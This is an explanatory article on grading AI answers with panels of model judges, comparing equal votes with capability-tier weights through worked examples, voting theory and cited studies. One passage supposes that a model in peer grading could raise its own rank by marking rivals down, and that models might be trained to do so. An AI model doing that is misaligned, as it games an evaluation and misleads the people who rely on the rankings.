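# Grading AI models' answers with a panel of other models and tier-weighted votes

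## How AI models grade each other's answers

AI models can grade written answers that no simple program can check. A model receives a question and another model's answer, and returns a score or a preference. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A grading panel uses several models and merges their scores into one consensus score per answer. Panels differ mainly in which models may grade which answers and how much each grader's score counts. One design keeps the model being tested, called the subject, off its own panel and gives more weight to graders from a higher tier, a capability class that the organisers assign before grading begins.

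### Why open-ended answers need a grader

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with a key. This method fails for tasks such as explaining a medical diagnosis, where many distinct answers can be equally valid (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025, *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*). It can also fail on short factual answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reports that a text-matching check penalised models from the company Cohere for writing dates in the British or Canadian style, because the answer key used the American one.

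People can ignore such differences, but their time is expensive. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid trained annotators about $25 an hour to compare pairs of answers for *PRIMEAPE*, a test set for model graders in seven languages. Each comparison took about 12 minutes, so all 2,205 would take about 440 hours and cost about $11,000. A developer who wants to compare a dozen models after every update cannot easily repeat that work.

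### What a grader receives and returns

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) gives the grader the typical input of the original question, the candidate answer, and either a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is one known to be correct or written by an expert, and a rubric is a list of written criteria the grader must apply.

In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve models grade one another using a detailed rubric. A 10 requires a correct, complete and well-justified answer. Scores of 7 to 9 allow minor omissions, 4 to 6 are for answers that are partly correct or miss a constraint, and 1 to 3 are for answers that are mostly wrong, evasive or unsupported. Graders must put correctness ahead of eloquence and penalise invented names and numbers. For creative questions, they instead judge coherence,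 usefulness and whether the answer follows the instructions. Each grader returns a whole-number score, a reason of 8 to 20 words and any flags that apply from a fixed list, such as "evasive" or "unsupported specifics".

Giving the grading model a reference answer can greatly reduce its errors. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When it first solved each problem separately and then used its own solution as a reference, that number fell to 3. GPT-4 had misgraded answers to some problems it could solve, apparently because the wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

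Grading takes two main forms. In pointwise grading, the grader gives each answer its own score. In pairwise grading, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. Pairwise grading can pick up small differences that a ten-point scale misses, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added. With twelve models, each question has 12 answers to score pointwise and 66 possible pairs to compare. Pointwise grading therefore takes less work, though Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to shift more than pairwise results when the grader changes.

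Pairwise verdicts also have to be converted into a ranking. Many studies do this with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. The choice of method affects the ranking. When Margalit and colleagues turned their pointwise scores into pairwise wins and losses and computed Elo ratings from them, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.755 with the ranking by average score, where 1 would mean an identical order. Part of the difference may be an artefact, since Elo ratings depend on the order in which the comparisons are processed.

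Graders of every generation so far have shown position bias, a preference that depends on where an answer appears, and length bias, a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers and found that GPT-4 kept its verdict only 65% of the time. The average was 64.8% across the twelve graders that Mikhailov and colleagues tested, although GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 83% to 87%. The same graders chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, compared with 60.2% for human annotators. Order still affects newer models on hard material. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a sound research plan and a copy with a planted flaw, after removing pairs that some models found easy. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time in any one order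 but only 43% of the time in both, while Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs. Position can also affect pointwise grading when one prompt contains several answers. Margalit and colleagues saw scores 0.39 points higher in a fixed first slot than under shuffling, though a single model occupied that slot throughout. The standard precaution in pairwise grading is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. Length bias needs a separate control, such as the word budget in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which reduced the longer summary's share of wins from 74% to 57% of decided pairs.

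### One grading round

A full round with recusal, which bars a model from grading its own answers, works as follows. The figures come from Margalit and colleagues' experiment.

1. The organisers put the same questions to every model and collect the answers. Twelve models each answered 420 questions in at most 200 words.
2. They remove the authors' names and shuffle the answers. Visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Anonymity is imperfect, since a grader may still recognise its own style.
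3. They recuse the subject. For each answer, the pool of graders then consists of the other eleven models.
4. Each remaining grader scores the answer alone, using the same rubric and without access to the other graders' scores.
5. The organisers combine the separate scores into a consensus score, in this case by taking the plain average.
6. They repeat the process for every subject and every question, then rank the models by their average consensus scores. The complete round produced 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 scores.

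Some organisers apply a broader recusal rule. Vossler and colleagues bar a grader from scoring any model in its own family (the same developer or training line), so Claude 3.5 Haiku may not grade Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This rule removes more votes, especially when one developer has several models in the pool.

The table below gives an invented example with four models and one question. Each row is a grader, and each column is a model being graded. The diagonal is empty because models don't grade their own answers.

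| Grader | Subject A | Subject B | Subject C | Subject D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Model B | 9 | | 7 | 6 |
| Model C | 8 | 8 | | 5 |
| Model D | 9 | 9 | 8 | |
| Consensus, equal votes | 8.67 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| Consensus, A and B count double | 8.75 | 7.75 | 6.80 | 5.00 |

Both consensus rows follow one formula. If s(i, j) is the score that grader i gives subject j, and w(i) is the weight of grader i's vote, then

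consensus(j) = Σ w(i) · s(i, j) ÷ Σ w(i),

where both sums run over the graders that remain after recusal. With equal votes every weight is 1. With tier weights, each grader's weight depends only on its tier. In the example, placing A and B in a higher tier leaves the order unchanged but widens A's lead over B from 0.67 to 1.00.

Recusal gives a strict grader a small advantage as a subject, because it is the only model that never receives its own low scores. Model A, the strictest grader in the table, gives an average score of 5.7, compared with 8.7 for model D. Researchers call a grader's steady tendency to score low or high its severity, and Margalit and colleagues found marked differences in it. When they put all the graders' scores on a common scale and ranked the models again, the top five kept their order and no model moved more than two places. Differences in severity therefore had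 little effect on the ranking with eleven graders per answer, but they would average out less with a panel of three.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It can overstate how well their judgments match when one verdict is very common. For example, two graders that each pass 90 of 100 answers would agree on about 82 by chance alone.

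Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the two graders in the example agree on 92 answers, kappa is about 0.56. For numerical scores, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a one-point difference as less serious than a five-point one. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, reports a weighted kappa of 0.94 between its model graders and a human expert.

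Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it handles any number of graders at once. *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses it partly for that reason, to compare two human annotators and a model together. Alpha also works when scores are missing, so it suits a table with cells left blank because a grader was recused.

All of these measures can be high even when the graders are wrong. Two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistake and agree perfectly, so agreement among graders is much stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

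### From a single judge to a panel

The current practice developed in about a year. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions covering areas such as writing, reasoning and coding, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another, which led to a single strong model becoming the default judge. The researchers also suggested that a judge might favour its own answers, but they could not tell from their data whether this happened.

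The same year, *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) had models rank each other. Every model answered the questions and reviewed pairs of answers. All reviewers began with equal weight. After each pass, a model's win rate as a contestant determined its weight as a reviewer, and the calculation repeated until the weights settled. Weak contestants ended up with almost no weight as reviewers. The scheme assumes that a model that answers well also judges well. Models also voted on their own answers, and the results got worse when the researchers set those votes to zero.

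In 2024, Verga and colleagues replaced the single large judge with three smaller models from different developers: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each model scored answers independently and had one vote. Together, they matched human judgements more closely than GPT-4 did. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then used a larger panel in *Language Model Council* (2024), in which 20 models responded to 100 interpersonal dilemmas and judged one another's replies on equal terms.

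Small panels with equal votes remain in use in 2026. *SecRespond* averages the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro, then checks whether any of them favoured models from its own family. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests how models handle political information, uses three smaller graders from model families it does not test and takes the majority of their yes-or-no verdicts.

### Four views on combining the votes

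The simplest rule gives every grader an equal vote, and its supporters rely on different models' errors cancelling out. Supporters of tier weights reply that a weak model's vote should count less than a strong one's, and that a fixed weight per tier is easy to state in advance and hard to manipulate later. Others would learn each grader's weight from its record, as Li and colleagues did with win rates, so that a strong model that grades badly loses influence. A fourth group considers the weights secondary and thinks organisers should first have people score a sample of the answers, then use those scores to test and correct the panel's grades.

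Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact. The first is how reliable model graders are, since a panel of very accurate graders needs little weighting and weighting may not help a panel of poor ones. The second is whether recusal removes all favouritism or leaves some behind, for instance between models of the same family. The third is how often graders make the same errors. If most of them fail on the same answers, extra votes add little under any set of weights, and the case for human labels is stronger. The fourth, which matters most for tier weights, is whether stronger models are better graders.

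## The case for giving every grader an equal vote

Most panels so far have given every grader one vote, including those in Zhao and colleagues' *Language Model Council* and in Margalit and colleagues' work. The main argument for this rule is that graders have different faults. One may mark short answers too harshly, while another overlooks missing steps. If these faults cause mistakes on different answers, or in opposite directions, the other graders can usually outvote a mistake, or averaging can remove most of it.

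Equal votes also spare the organisers from deciding which model grades best, which can be hard to establish even for a simple task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, using twelve combinations of prompt and rating scale. Five models agreed best with human raters at least once for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the toxicity set-ups and ninth in two others. Giving it extra weight after one of the good results could have made the panel worse.

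Supporters also point to cost, since several small models together can be cheaper than one large one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical basis for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, an odd number of voters, n, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. If p is above one half, a majority of three or more voters is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 0%.

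The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

Suppose three graders independently decide whether an answer passes, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such graders this rises to 83.7%, and with nine to 90.1%. If each grader is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is less accurate than a single grader, at 35.2%.

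The theorem still holds when graders differ slightly in skill. If three independent graders have accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%, their majority vote is correct 78.5% of the time, which beats the best of them alone. But with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the majority is correct only 79.2% of the time, and the organisers would do better to use the first grader alone. Supporters of tier weights are thinking of panels like this one.

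Shared errors do more damage. If three graders are each right 70% of the time, but the third always gives the same verdict as the first, those two always form a majority and the panel's accuracy drops back to 70%. Real graders don't copy each other so exactly, but Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine graders provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

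Averaging numerical scores also reduces independent errors. If N graders are unbiased and make independent errors with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/N, so three graders would have a typical error about 42% smaller than one grader. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the graders share. If every grader scores long answers half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high.

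### Small panels against one strong grader

In 2024 Verga and colleagues compared their panel of three smaller models with GPT-4 on three kinds of task. In the first, the graders checked answers to single-step factual questions against a reference answer. The second used questions that required several searches, and the third used 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The panel decided by majority vote whether an answer was right or wrong. The Arena answers were scored on a five-point scale, so the panel averaged its scores there, because three graders often produced no clear majority.

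The table gives each grader's agreement (Cohen's kappa) with human annotators on three sets of single-step questions. The last column gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each grader's ranking of models on the Arena prompts and the ranking from human votes.

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Arena ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
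| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 in every column, but its lead over its best member was much smaller, and Haiku alone did better on HotpotQA. The panel's main advantage was consistency. It came first or second throughout, whereas Command R was the best single grader on TriviaQA and the worst on HotpotQA. On the multi-step HotpotQA questions, the panel's estimates of the tested models' accuracy also differed less from the human figures, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5.

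GPT-4's deficit was partly due to the prompt. When the researchers told it not to overthink and to ignore the wider factual accuracy of the answer, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. They suspected it had been using its background knowledge when the task was only to compare the answer with a reference. They did not test mathematics or reasoning, where a small grader's lack of knowledge might matter more.

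At the prices of the time, the panel cost $1.25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.25 per million of output. GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30, which made the panel seven to eight times cheaper. That saving depends on choosing small models, because a panel of three leading models costs about three times as much as one of them.

The newer evidence also favours small mixed panels, though the gains can be slight in absolute terms. Vaugrante and Hagendorff collected ratings from 10 people for each sentiment sentence and 15 for each toxicity sentence, then formed every possible group of three graders that used different models. They measured bias as the gap between a grader's average rating and the human average across all sentences. Compared with a single grader, the groups of three reduced average bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity. The single graders' bias was already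 small, at 0.07 and 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 7, so the groups removed only about 0.03 and 0.06 points. A group can reduce this bias by combining a generous model with a strict one, even if it still misjudges many individual sentences.

The choice of models accounted for most of the reduction in bias. Groups of three models with the same prompt and scale still cut it by 27.9% and 18.6%. For toxicity, using one model with three different scales cut the bias by 4.6% once the researchers excluded a scale from −3 to 3 that had distorted the ratings. With that scale included, the reduction was 25.2%. The largest gain came from adding a second grader, and graders beyond the third added little.

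*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) found a similar plateau with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Error fell sharply when panels grew from one grader to three, but the benefit of adding a fourth was within the normal variation between panels. Condorcet's theorem predicts that the majority vote of independent graders would keep getting more accurate, rising from 78.4% with three graders to 90.1% with nine in the earlier example. A plateau at three is therefore a sign that the graders share many of their errors.

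Larger improvements are possible on harder material. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) used the median of three open-weight graders to mark long legal opinions like those German law students write in their state examination. They cite an earlier study that compared 27 models' marks with examiners' marks on German exam scripts. In that study, pooling several models produced a weighted kappa up to 0.15 higher than any single model's.

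### Peers ranking peers

A peer round has no outside judge with a special role. Margalit and colleagues, whose code is released as PeerRank, had the twelve models also write the questions. To check the resulting scores, they ran the same procedure on two sets of questions with known answers: 264 from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 611 mathematics word problems from GSM8K. Across the twelve models, the average peer score correlated with accuracy at 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on GSM8K. The scores that models gave their own TruthfulQA answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.538, which supports leaving them out.

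Individual grades were less dependable than these averages. One of the researchers rated 540 answers to the models' own questions, and those ratings correlated with the peer scores at 0.520. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the noise in single grades, so a panel can rank models well while misjudging many answers. The experiment shows that equal votes can work in a panel of mixed strength, but it did not test weighted votes, which might have done better.

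Recusal stops a model from raising its own score in peer grading, but the model can still improve its rank by marking its rivals down. The models in this experiment had no instruction to do so. If developers began training models to climb such a leaderboard, organisers might have to split the models into groups and let each one grade only those it was not competing with.

Some peer panels collect rankings instead of scores, which removes differences in how harshly graders score. In Guo, Xie and colleagues' *League of LLMs* (2026), eight models took turns writing a question and a reference answer. The other seven answered, and every model graded all the answers except its own. For mathematics, the researchers used the Borda count, which adds up the points each answer gets for its place in each grader's ranking, here from six for first to zero for seventh. They report 70.7% consistency in the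 top four places across runs, which measures the ranking's stability but not its accuracy.

Even with equal votes, two sensible rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose three graders rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, the Borda count gives B seven points and A six, so B wins, but three of the five graders prefer A to B. The Kemeny–Young method picks the order that contradicts the fewest of the graders' pairwise preferences. The order A, B, C contradicts four of them and B, A, C contradicts five, so A wins. B wins the Borda count only because two graders placed A last, and a grader might do the same to hurt a strong rival.

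*LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such rules, using six models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generations. Each model ranked all six answers to every question, including its own. The researchers compared each question's combined ranking with the models' ranking on Chatbot Arena. On a set of general questions, the median correlation was 0.571 for Kemeny–Young, 0.504 for the average rank and 0.371 for the best single grader. The means were closer together, at 0.367, 0.300 and 0.313 respectively, and by this measure averaging the ranks did slightly worse than the best single grader. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first places, had a mean correlation of −0.151.

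The Arena ranking is a rough standard because it describes the models overall, not their individual answers. When a weaker model writes the best answer to a question, a grader that correctly favours it loses marks. Even so, the differences between the rules show that the choice of rule still matters when every grader has an equal vote.

Two other results from the experiment support peer panels. When Gao and colleagues removed the models' votes for themselves, no model's average place under Kemeny–Young moved by more than about 0.3 on the general questions. Correlations were also similar when each grader ranked only three of the six answers, which would make large rounds much cheaper.

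### When one grader fails

A grader sometimes fails completely. It may return text that the scoring software cannot read and records as zero, give almost every answer top marks, or score out of 100 when the rubric specifies 10. The next table shows how four equal-vote rules handle such failures when four working graders give an answer 7, 8, 8 and 9 out of 10 and a fifth fails. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging, and the majority rule passes an answer if most graders give it at least 7.

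| Rule | Working graders only | Fifth returns 0 | Fifth returns 10 | Fifth returns 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.00 | 6.40 | 8.40 | 22.40 |
| Median | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 8.00 | 7.67 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Majority | Pass, 4–0 | Pass, 4–1 | Pass, 5–0 | Pass, 5–0 |

The median is the most stable numerical rule in this example, but it discards information. It would stay at 8 if the lowest working grader changed its score from 7 to 2 after finding a serious error. The majority rule is also stable, but it treats a barely adequate answer and an excellent one alike. Neither rule helps when a lone grader is right and the others are wrong. A minority-veto rule, which rejects an answer if even a few graders fail it, is meant for that situation.

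Acharya and colleagues analysed the mean's weakness mathematically. They assume that a working grader is right on average and that grader i fails on a share α(i) of answers. If t is the true score and m(i) is the grader's average score when it fails, the expected error of the mean is

(1/N) · Σ α(i) · (m(i) − t).

If one of five graders returns 0 on a tenth of all answers, the expected error for an answer worth 8 is 0.1 × (0 − 8) ÷ 5 = −0.16 points. This is modest, but the formula sets no limit on m(i), so an extreme enough failed score can move the mean by any amount, however many graders are on the panel.

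This worst case can happen only if the software accepts scores outside the permitted scale. With a range check that rejects anything outside 1 to 10, a faulty grader in a panel of five can still shift the mean, but by at most 1.8 points.

The researchers propose replacing the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the graders' scores. With one score per answer, this is the ordinary median. The two differ when graders rate several qualities at once. If an answer deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both accuracy and clarity, a failed grader might give it 0 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. Each score is possible alone, but the pair is far from the other graders' ratings, so the geometric median reduces its influence.

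To test the idea, they replaced a share of the scores from panels of three graders with artificial failures. When 30% of the scores were random mixtures of the lowest and highest marks, the geometric median reduced one panel's typical error from about 1.45 to 1.18 on a scale from 0 to 4. When 40% of the scores were extreme off-scale values, the typical error was about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median, which is still more than twice the length of the scale. No median is reliable when most of the scores are bad, and at that failure rate two or more of the three scores are bad for about 35% of answers.

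Natural failures were much rarer. Unreadable output affected 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, although the smallest model failed on a third of the items in the second. When failed graders returned zeros, the mean and the geometric median gave similar results. With no added failures, the geometric median's error was higher than the mean's by 0.9% in the median case and by 6.4% at most. The geometric median therefore protects a panel with an unreliable member while adding little error, but the mean is slightly better when graders make only small, unbiased errors.

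The mathematical guarantee for the geometric median is weaker than the experimental evidence. One version assumes that the graders' errors are independent and holds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where N is the number of graders and β is a safety margin below one half. For three graders, this lower bound is never more than 31%. A second version allows for correlated graders and holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1/(β²M), where M is the effective number of graders. Because β is below one half, this bound is positive only if M is greater than 4. The correlations that Acharya and colleagues measured put M at about 1.5 for three graders and little more than 2 for a panel of any size. The second version therefore guarantees nothing for such panels, although Acharya and colleagues describe it as still informative, and the case for using the geometric median with them rests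 on the experiments.

### Why graders should score alone

Equal voting loses much of its value if graders influence one another before they vote. Graders that see an early score may move their own scores towards it, and the panel then counts one opinion several times.

Guerra, Qu and Hu's *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested whether models grade differently when they can see other replies. Six models rated the same answers on a five-point scale, with and without six replies presented as other people's. On TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when the visible replies were all correct and lower when they were all wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini shifted in the opposite direction, while Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed.

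These opposite shifts might partly cancel in a mixed panel, but the remainder would depend on which models were in it. The graders saw other answers to the question but not other graders' scores, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about copying. In a part that tests copying more directly, four small models answered questions, saw six replies and answered again. On TruthfulQA, their average support for a particular false answer, as measured by a text classifier, was 14.2% when they saw no replies. It rose to 32.6% after six wrong replies and fell only to 9.0% after six correct ones. If graders respond to one another's verdicts in the same way, discussion would spread mistakes more readily than it corrected them.

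In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) had panels of 50 agents estimate the time of an event, then revise their estimates after seeing those of certain neighbours. When the agents formed a ring and used more reasoning, neighbours gave similar times, but the panel's estimates still covered the entire clock in all 20 trials. When the researchers rearranged the connections so that agents no longer saw only those next to them, the whole panel agreed in all 25 of the main trials. The event had no correct time, so this agreement is not evidence of accuracy. The prompt also told agents to give their neighbours' estimates as much weight as their own, which made some convergence likely.

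In a smaller test without that instruction, the agents scored three short passages from 1 to 100 and could see their neighbours' scores. Rearranging the connections again made agreement more even across the panel, but Hirota and colleagues found no evidence that it made the scores more accurate. An organiser who saw only the final scores could mistake the effect of the connections for independent agreement.

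There is still a reasonable argument for discussion, since a grader that has found a hidden error could point it out to the others, whereas a silent vote would leave it in the minority. Organisers can keep this benefit by recording every grader's score before the discussion starts. Similarly, when graders need to see how a group of models reached its answer, Guerra and colleagues suggest having them rate the answer blind first, then showing them the discussion and reporting whether the rating changes.

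## The case for weighting graders by capability tier

In Condorcet's theorem, every voter is equally accurate, but a pool of graders may include both a developer's largest model and its cheapest. Tier weighting gives every grader in a capability class the same fixed weight, whichever model it is scoring. The consensus score is still Σ (weight × score) ÷ Σ weight over all the graders except the model being scored, so only the list of graders changes from one model to the next.

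No published study appears to have tested this rule directly, so the case for it draws on voting theory and on experiments with other kinds of weights.

### A panel with three tiers

Suppose the pool has five models. A and B are in the top tier and have weight 3, C and D are in the middle tier and have weight 2, and E is in the bottom tier and has weight 1. C has answered a question, so the other four grade its answer.

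| Grader | Weight | Score for C's answer | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| D | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| E | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 25 | 60 |

The tier-weighted score is 60 ÷ 9 = 6.67, the plain mean is 25 ÷ 4 = 6.25, and the median is 6.5. Most of the gap between the two means comes from E, whose low score counts for a ninth of the weighted result instead of a quarter. Giving E less weight makes the score more accurate if E misread the rubric, but less accurate if E was the only grader to spot a real error.

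### Why supporters favour tiers

The main argument for tiers is that weak graders miss errors. A model that cannot solve a problem may give full marks to a fluent wrong solution, and three such models can outvote two that found the mistake. If each strong grader's vote counts as 3 and each weak grader's as 1, the two strong graders win by 6 to 3. Tier weighting assumes that a more capable model is also a better grader, which may not hold for every task. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of graders for software engineering, found that frontier models had no consistent advantage across tasks and criteria.

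Low weights also limit the effect of a weak grader's failure. If E failed and returned 0 for C's answer, the tier-weighted score would fall by 0.44 points and the plain mean by 1.00. But if A returned 0, the tier-weighted score would fall by 2.67 points and the plain mean by 2.00. Organisers can limit this risk with a weighted median, the score at which the running total of weights, counted from the lowest score up, passes half the total weight. The weighted median for C's answer is 7, and would drop to 6 if A returned 0.

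Tiers also need no labelled data. Organisers can draw up a tier list from public information before any model has answered a question, whereas methods that learn weights from the graders' record have to collect that record first. Tiers are therefore useful for new or private questions that people have not yet scored.

Finally, if the organisers publish the weights in advance, nobody can adjust them later to get the result they want. For example, if D's answer to the same question gets 6 from A, 6 from B, 7 from C and 8 from E, its plain mean is 6.75, and D beats C when votes are equal. Its tier-weighted score is 58 ÷ 9 = 6.44, so C wins when votes are weighted. An organiser who chose the weights after seeing these scores could choose the winner. Even when the tiers are published first, the organiser has some freedom in deciding where each model belongs, so equal voting, which has no tiers,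 leaves less room for manipulation.

### Fixed weights in existing tools

The closest published examples are in software documentation. Arize's *LLM Jury*, a guide to building panels with the company's evaluation software, gives GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 a weight of 1.0 each and Gemini 2.5 Flash a weight of 0.8. The weights reflect how much the user trusts each model, and the software combines the scores using the weighted average described above. Arize recommends the method for grading answers without a reference answer. It does not call the weights tiers, and it gives no evidence that they make the scores more accurate. They would not change the result of a yes-or-no vote, because any two of the three graders would still outvote the third.

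TruLens' *LLM Jury* describes a similar tool and includes a panel weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, based on the graders' results on an earlier benchmark. If a grader fails, the software divides its weight among the others in proportion to their own weights. TruLens also advises that "diversity beats size" when choosing graders and that small, cheap models are often good enough. This advice fits poorly with a rule that gives the largest models the most votes.

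Other tools have some of the parts of tier-weighted voting. The software package *Multi-LLM council system with peer review and synthesis* groups models by release class and uses the groups to choose a panel. Its quick setting, for example, calls on mini, flash and Haiku models. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, mention weighted voting as an option in their evaluation tool but don't explain how to set the weights. *Taming Scylla* (2026), a framework for testing coding agents, uses Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as graders. These three release classes from one developer could form three tiers, but the framework takes the unweighted mean of their scores. *AGORA* (2026) compares weights learned from data with five simpler rules, such as dropping the grader that agrees least with the others, but none of those five rules uses capability tiers.

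### What unequal weights cost

Unequal weights lower the effective number of graders, meaning the number of independent graders with equal votes that would average out as much error. If the graders' errors are independent and equally large, this number is

(Σ weight)² ÷ Σ weight².

For C's graders, the effective number is 9² ÷ (3² + 3² + 2² + 1²) = 81 ÷ 23, or about 3.5, although the organisers pay for four. The typical error of the consensus score is therefore 6.6% larger than with equal votes. Steeper weights of 9, 3 and 1 in place of 3, 2 and 1 would lower the effective number to 2.8. Shared errors would reduce it further.

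The loss is worth accepting if the lower tiers are less accurate. When graders are unbiased and make independent errors, the most accurate average weights each one in proportion to 1 ÷ the variance of its errors. Weights of 3:2:1 are therefore right if a bottom-tier grader's typical error is about 1.7 times a top-tier grader's, and a middle-tier grader's is about 1.2 times. These weights would then make the typical error of C's score 9% smaller than equal votes would. If the order of accuracy were reversed, with the bottom tier having the smallest errors and the top tier the largest, the same weights would make it 19% larger than equal votes would.

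Tier weights can also raise or lower scores overall. In *Taming Scylla*, Opus was the strictest grader and Haiku the most generous, so giving Opus more weight would lower the consensus scores. Tier weights would also change how much recusal helps strict graders. If A and B give every answer 6, while C, D and E give every answer 7, A leads C by 0.29 points with tier weights and by 0.25 with equal votes. Putting the scores on a common scale first, as Margalit and colleagues did, removes this lead under either rule.

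### The best weights for a pass-or-fail verdict

For pass-or-fail verdicts, voting theory gives exact weights. Suppose the graders' errors are independent and half of all answers deserve to pass. Each grader is right with probability p, whether the answer is good or bad. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, set out the most accurate rule. It is a weighted majority vote in which each voter's weight is

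log(p ÷ (1 − p)).

The formula comes from comparing how likely the votes would be for a good answer and for a bad one. Say A passes an answer, while B and D fail it. If the answer is good, A is right and the others are wrong, which has probability

p(A) × (1 − p(B)) × (1 − p(D)).

If the answer is bad, A is wrong and the others are right, which has probability

(1 − p(A)) × p(B) × p(D).

The panel should pass the answer if the probability for a good answer is the larger one. Write odds(A) for p(A) ÷ (1 − p(A)), and likewise for B and D. The condition then becomes odds(A) > odds(B) × odds(D). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the panel should pass the answer if

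log odds(A) > log odds(B) + log odds(D).

Each grader's vote has a weight equal to the logarithm of the grader's odds of being right. A grader that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight.

Because these weights are logarithms, a grader with weight 2 must have the square of the odds of a grader with weight 1, and a grader with weight 3 must have the cube. If a bottom-tier grader is right 70% of the time, its odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Weights of 3:2:1 are then right if the middle tier is 84% accurate (odds of 5.4) and the top tier is 93% accurate (odds of 12.7). The next table gives the right weights for other accuracies.

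| Top tier | Middle tier | Bottom tier | Right weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 69% | 60% | 3 : 2 : 1 |
| 93% | 84% | 70% | 3 : 2 : 1 |
| 98.5% | 94% | 80% | 3 : 2 : 1 |
| 80% | 78% | 76% | 1.2 : 1.1 : 1 |

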